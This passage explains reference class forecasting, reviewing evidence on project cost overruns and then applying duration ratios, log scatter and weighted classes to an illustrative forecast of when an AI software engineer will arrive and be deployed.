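*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports the largest test on real decisions. Before Britain adopted the method, 50 large public projects had gone over budget by an average of 38 percent. The average overrun for 39 transport projects approved afterwards was 5 percent.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The earlier projects were of many kinds, while 35 of the later ones were roads, which tend to overrun less. Adding an uplift also makes any budget harder to exceed. A better test is whether the budgets matched the risk that each government had accepted. Britain aimed for 50 percent of projects to finish within budget, and 62 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. The United States, which relied on simulations instead, aimed for 70 percent, and 53 percent did.

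British projects therefore went over budget at a rate closer to the stated risk. The method had corrected the bias, but individual projects still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. Park also had to leave out cancelled and unfinished projects, which probably included some of the worst.

The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reviews other tests of reference class forecasting. On 56 construction projects, the method was more accurate than both simulation and projections from progress to date, and it predicted costs best when the past projects came from the same company. On 420 Turkish buildings, it was most accurate early on, but other methods were more accurate once the design was finished. On Saudi infrastructure, a model based on the causes of past overruns was more accurate than reference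 class forecasting. For eight car plants, combining the reference class with a statistical model produced smaller errors than using either alone.

The consultants who wrote that review also supplied much of the data for the official uplifts, so they had a stake in its findings. The department asked outside academics to check their work. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) agreed that the method suits early estimates, when planners know few details. But they wanted tests on projects that the consultants hadn't used to calculate the uplifts, and better evidence that 20 to 30 past projects are enough.

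The method may help with personal projects too. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, had people recall how much later than predicted they had finished similar projects, then use that delay to predict when they would finish a new one. Their predictions were less optimistic in three of four studies. In two other studies, people who believed that they usually finished late didn't make less optimistic predictions. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough unless people also use the length of their past delays to make the prediction.

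Some critics worry that planners will start with a lower estimate if they know an uplift will be added. Contractors may also spend a generous budget simply because it is there, although the Hong Kong researchers found no strong evidence of this. The first objection also applies to AI. If laboratories learn that readers add 30 percent to every roadmap's timeline, they can announce earlier dates, and the old correction will be too small.

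Another objection is that the future may not resemble the past. This is a bigger problem for AI than for roads, so a correction for AI should draw on more than one reference class.

### The steps for an AI timeline

1. **Restate the forecast.** Write down the event, the test that would show it has happened, the start date, the median wait and who made the forecast. If somebody says "by 2029", find out whether they mean that 2029 is as likely as not or nearly certain.
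2. **Sort it by kind.** Decide whether it is a plan for the forecaster's own project, an outsider's arrival date, a trend or a deployment date. It can be more than one of these.
3. **Find the duration ratios for each class.** You need their median and their scatter, including cases that are still unfinished. Convert any pace, such as the AI Futures Project's, into a ratio.
4. **Correct the median and the range.** Multiply the forecast wait by the median ratio, then use the scatter of past ratios to work out a new range. This replaces the forecaster's own range.
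5. **Mix the results.** Give each class a weight, and average the probabilities that the classes give for the same date.
6. **Adjust for new evidence.** Use only what has come out since the forecast and isn't already reflected in the ratios.
7. **Set a date for review.** Say in advance what you expect to have happened by then.

The scatter in the third step is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the ratios, or log scatter. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, you can estimate it from two published figures:

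log scatter = ln(80th percentile ratio ÷ median ratio) ÷ 0.84

For Hong Kong's earliest estimates, this equals ln(1.75 ÷ 1.26) ÷ 0.84, or 0.39. The other figures in the table come from the Department for Transport and measure delay from the final decision to build.

| Projects | Number | Median ratio | 80th percentile ratio | Log scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong roads, earliest stage | Up to 22 | 1.26 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
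| Roads, all countries | 340 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Rail, all countries | 133 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 0.35 |
| IT, all countries | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| IT, United Kingdom | 36 | 1.51 | 2.40 | 0.55 |

The two IT rows show how much the choice of reference class matters. A British IT project planned for two years would typically take two years based on the international record, but three based on the British one. The British record matches the project more closely but is much smaller. With 20 projects and a log scatter of 0.5, the median ratio has a margin of error of about 15 percent either way, and the extremes are much less certain.

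### A worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI laboratory says it will have "an AI software engineer" in two years. That phrase could mean many things, so the first step is to restate the claim so that it can be tested. The laboratory's system must complete 80 percent of a fixed set of unpublished programming tasks without human help, in a test that outsiders run. Each task takes a junior engineer about a day. The laboratory confirms that 24 months, counted from December 2026, is its median estimate and includes no margin for delay.

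This is both a project plan and a forecast of AI capability, so two classes apply, and they point in opposite directions.

All the inputs are illustrative. Class A, past plans, has a median ratio of 1.3 and a log scatter of 0.5, in line with the projects in the table. Class B, AI capability forecasts, has a median ratio of 0.6 and a log scatter of 0.7, which is a guess. The median ratio matches the 2025 survey's forecast for Cybench, but other forecasts in that survey were accurate or too early.

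For each class, with *M* as the corrected median and *s* as the log scatter:

*M* = 24 × median ratio

80% range = *M* ÷ e^(1.28*s*) to *M* × e^(1.28*s*)

chance of arrival within *t* months = Φ(ln(*t* ÷ *M*) ÷ *s*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Class A has a median of 24 × 1.3 = 31.2 months. Its chance of arrival within 24 months is Φ(ln(24 ÷ 31.2) ÷ 0.5) = Φ(−0.52), or about 30 percent.

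| Weights | Median (months) | 80% range (months) | Chance within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 31 | 16–59 | 30% |
| Class B only | 14 | 6–35 | 77% |
| Half each | 23 | 8–51 | 53% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 28 | 12–56 | 39% |

With equal weights, the two corrections nearly cancel, so the median stays close to the laboratory's estimate of 24 months. But the range is wider than either reference class gives alone, with a late end more than six times its early end. If the laboratory had said it was 80 percent sure of finishing in 18 to 30 months, the correction would barely change its central date but would put the probability of finishing in that range below 80 percent.

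Equal weights suit someone with no reason to prefer either class. Someone who thinks the system depends on an untested training method and an unfinished data centre might give class A a weight of 80 percent, which lowers the chance of arrival within 24 months to 39 percent. The illustrative ratios matter about as much as the weights. If class B's median ratio were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the chance with equal weights would be 46 percent instead of 53.

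The choice of uplift works differently here, because an early arrival can do as much harm as a late one. With equal weights, a business that needs the system and accepts a 20 percent risk of delay should plan for 39 months. Under the same forecast, a regulator that needs rules in place before the system arrives and accepts a 20 percent risk of being late has only about 12 months.

### New evidence and the review

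Suppose that in January 2027 the laboratory publishes a better interim result than it had planned. You judge that such a result is twice as likely if the laboratory will meet its date as if it won't. The odds of meeting the date were 53 to 47, so they become 106 to 47, a probability of about 70 percent.

That adjustment is fair only if the result is new. If the laboratory knew about it in December, its 24-month estimate already included it. A result that only matches the plan is much weaker evidence, because the laboratory already expected it. And if you raise class B's weight because AI has been progressing quickly, raising the final probability for the same reason would count that progress twice.

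The passing of time is evidence too. With equal weights, the chance of arrival within the first 12 months was 21 percent. If you review the forecast in December 2027 and the system hasn't arrived, you should remove that 21 percent and rescale the rest:

(53 − 21) ÷ (100 − 21) = 41%

The delay also changes the weights. The chance that the system would take more than a year was 97 percent under class A and 60 percent under class B, so class A's weight rises from 50 to about 62 percent (97 ÷ 157). The 41 percent figure already includes this change, so applying it again would count the delay twice.

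### The same date for deployment

Suppose a large employer says it will replace all its junior engineers with such a system by December 2028. This is also a 24-month forecast, but class B should get no weight, because its ratios measure how soon AI reached a test score rather than how soon anyone used it at work.

Class A still applies because the employer is planning its own project, but companies' past promises about deploying new technology would be a better main class. Suppose, again for illustration, that this class C has a median ratio of 2 and a log scatter of 0.8. Promises about driverless cars missed by more, but those are famous failures. With 70 percent of the weight on C and 30 percent on A, the median is about 40 months, and the chance of deployment within 24 months is 23 percent.

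You can check the 23 percent estimate against the 53 percent capability forecast. If the employer is waiting for this laboratory's system, it can't replace its junior engineers until the system exists, so the chance of replacement must be below 53 percent. The estimate meets that condition, but it implies that if the laboratory succeeds in time, the employer has a better than 40 percent chance of replacing all its junior engineers by the same date. Since the system might appear only a few months before the deadline, even 23 percent may be too high.

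### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a forecast that somebody has already corrected | The date includes a margin, or an analyst has already adjusted a company's date | Applying class A's ratio twice gives 41 months instead of 31 |
| Using the mean of a fat-tailed class | The mean is far above the median | Hong Kong's mean delay turns 24 months into 38, and its median into 30 |
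| Applying capability ratios to deployment | The evidence is a test score, but the forecast is about use at work | The employer's chance looks like 53% instead of 23% |
| Choosing the class after seeing the answer | There is only one class, with no reason for leaving out the others | Any chance from 30% to 77% can look justified |

The Hong Kong researchers designed their uplifts for base estimates, which exclude the planners' own allowances for risk. They found that early budgets that already included those allowances tended to be too high, so adding the uplifts would have corrected for risk twice and made the error worse.

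De Reyck and colleagues prefer the mean for judging whether public projects are worth their cost, because the total bill for many projects depends on the average overrun, including the disasters. For correcting a single date, the median and a range are better.

Choosing the reference class after seeing the forecast date is the hardest mistake to spot, because the planner can usually give a reason for the choice. Edinburgh's planners argued that the data for the riskier class didn't reflect Britain's 40 years of building light rail. A planner can guard against this by having someone who hasn't seen the date choose the classes and weights.
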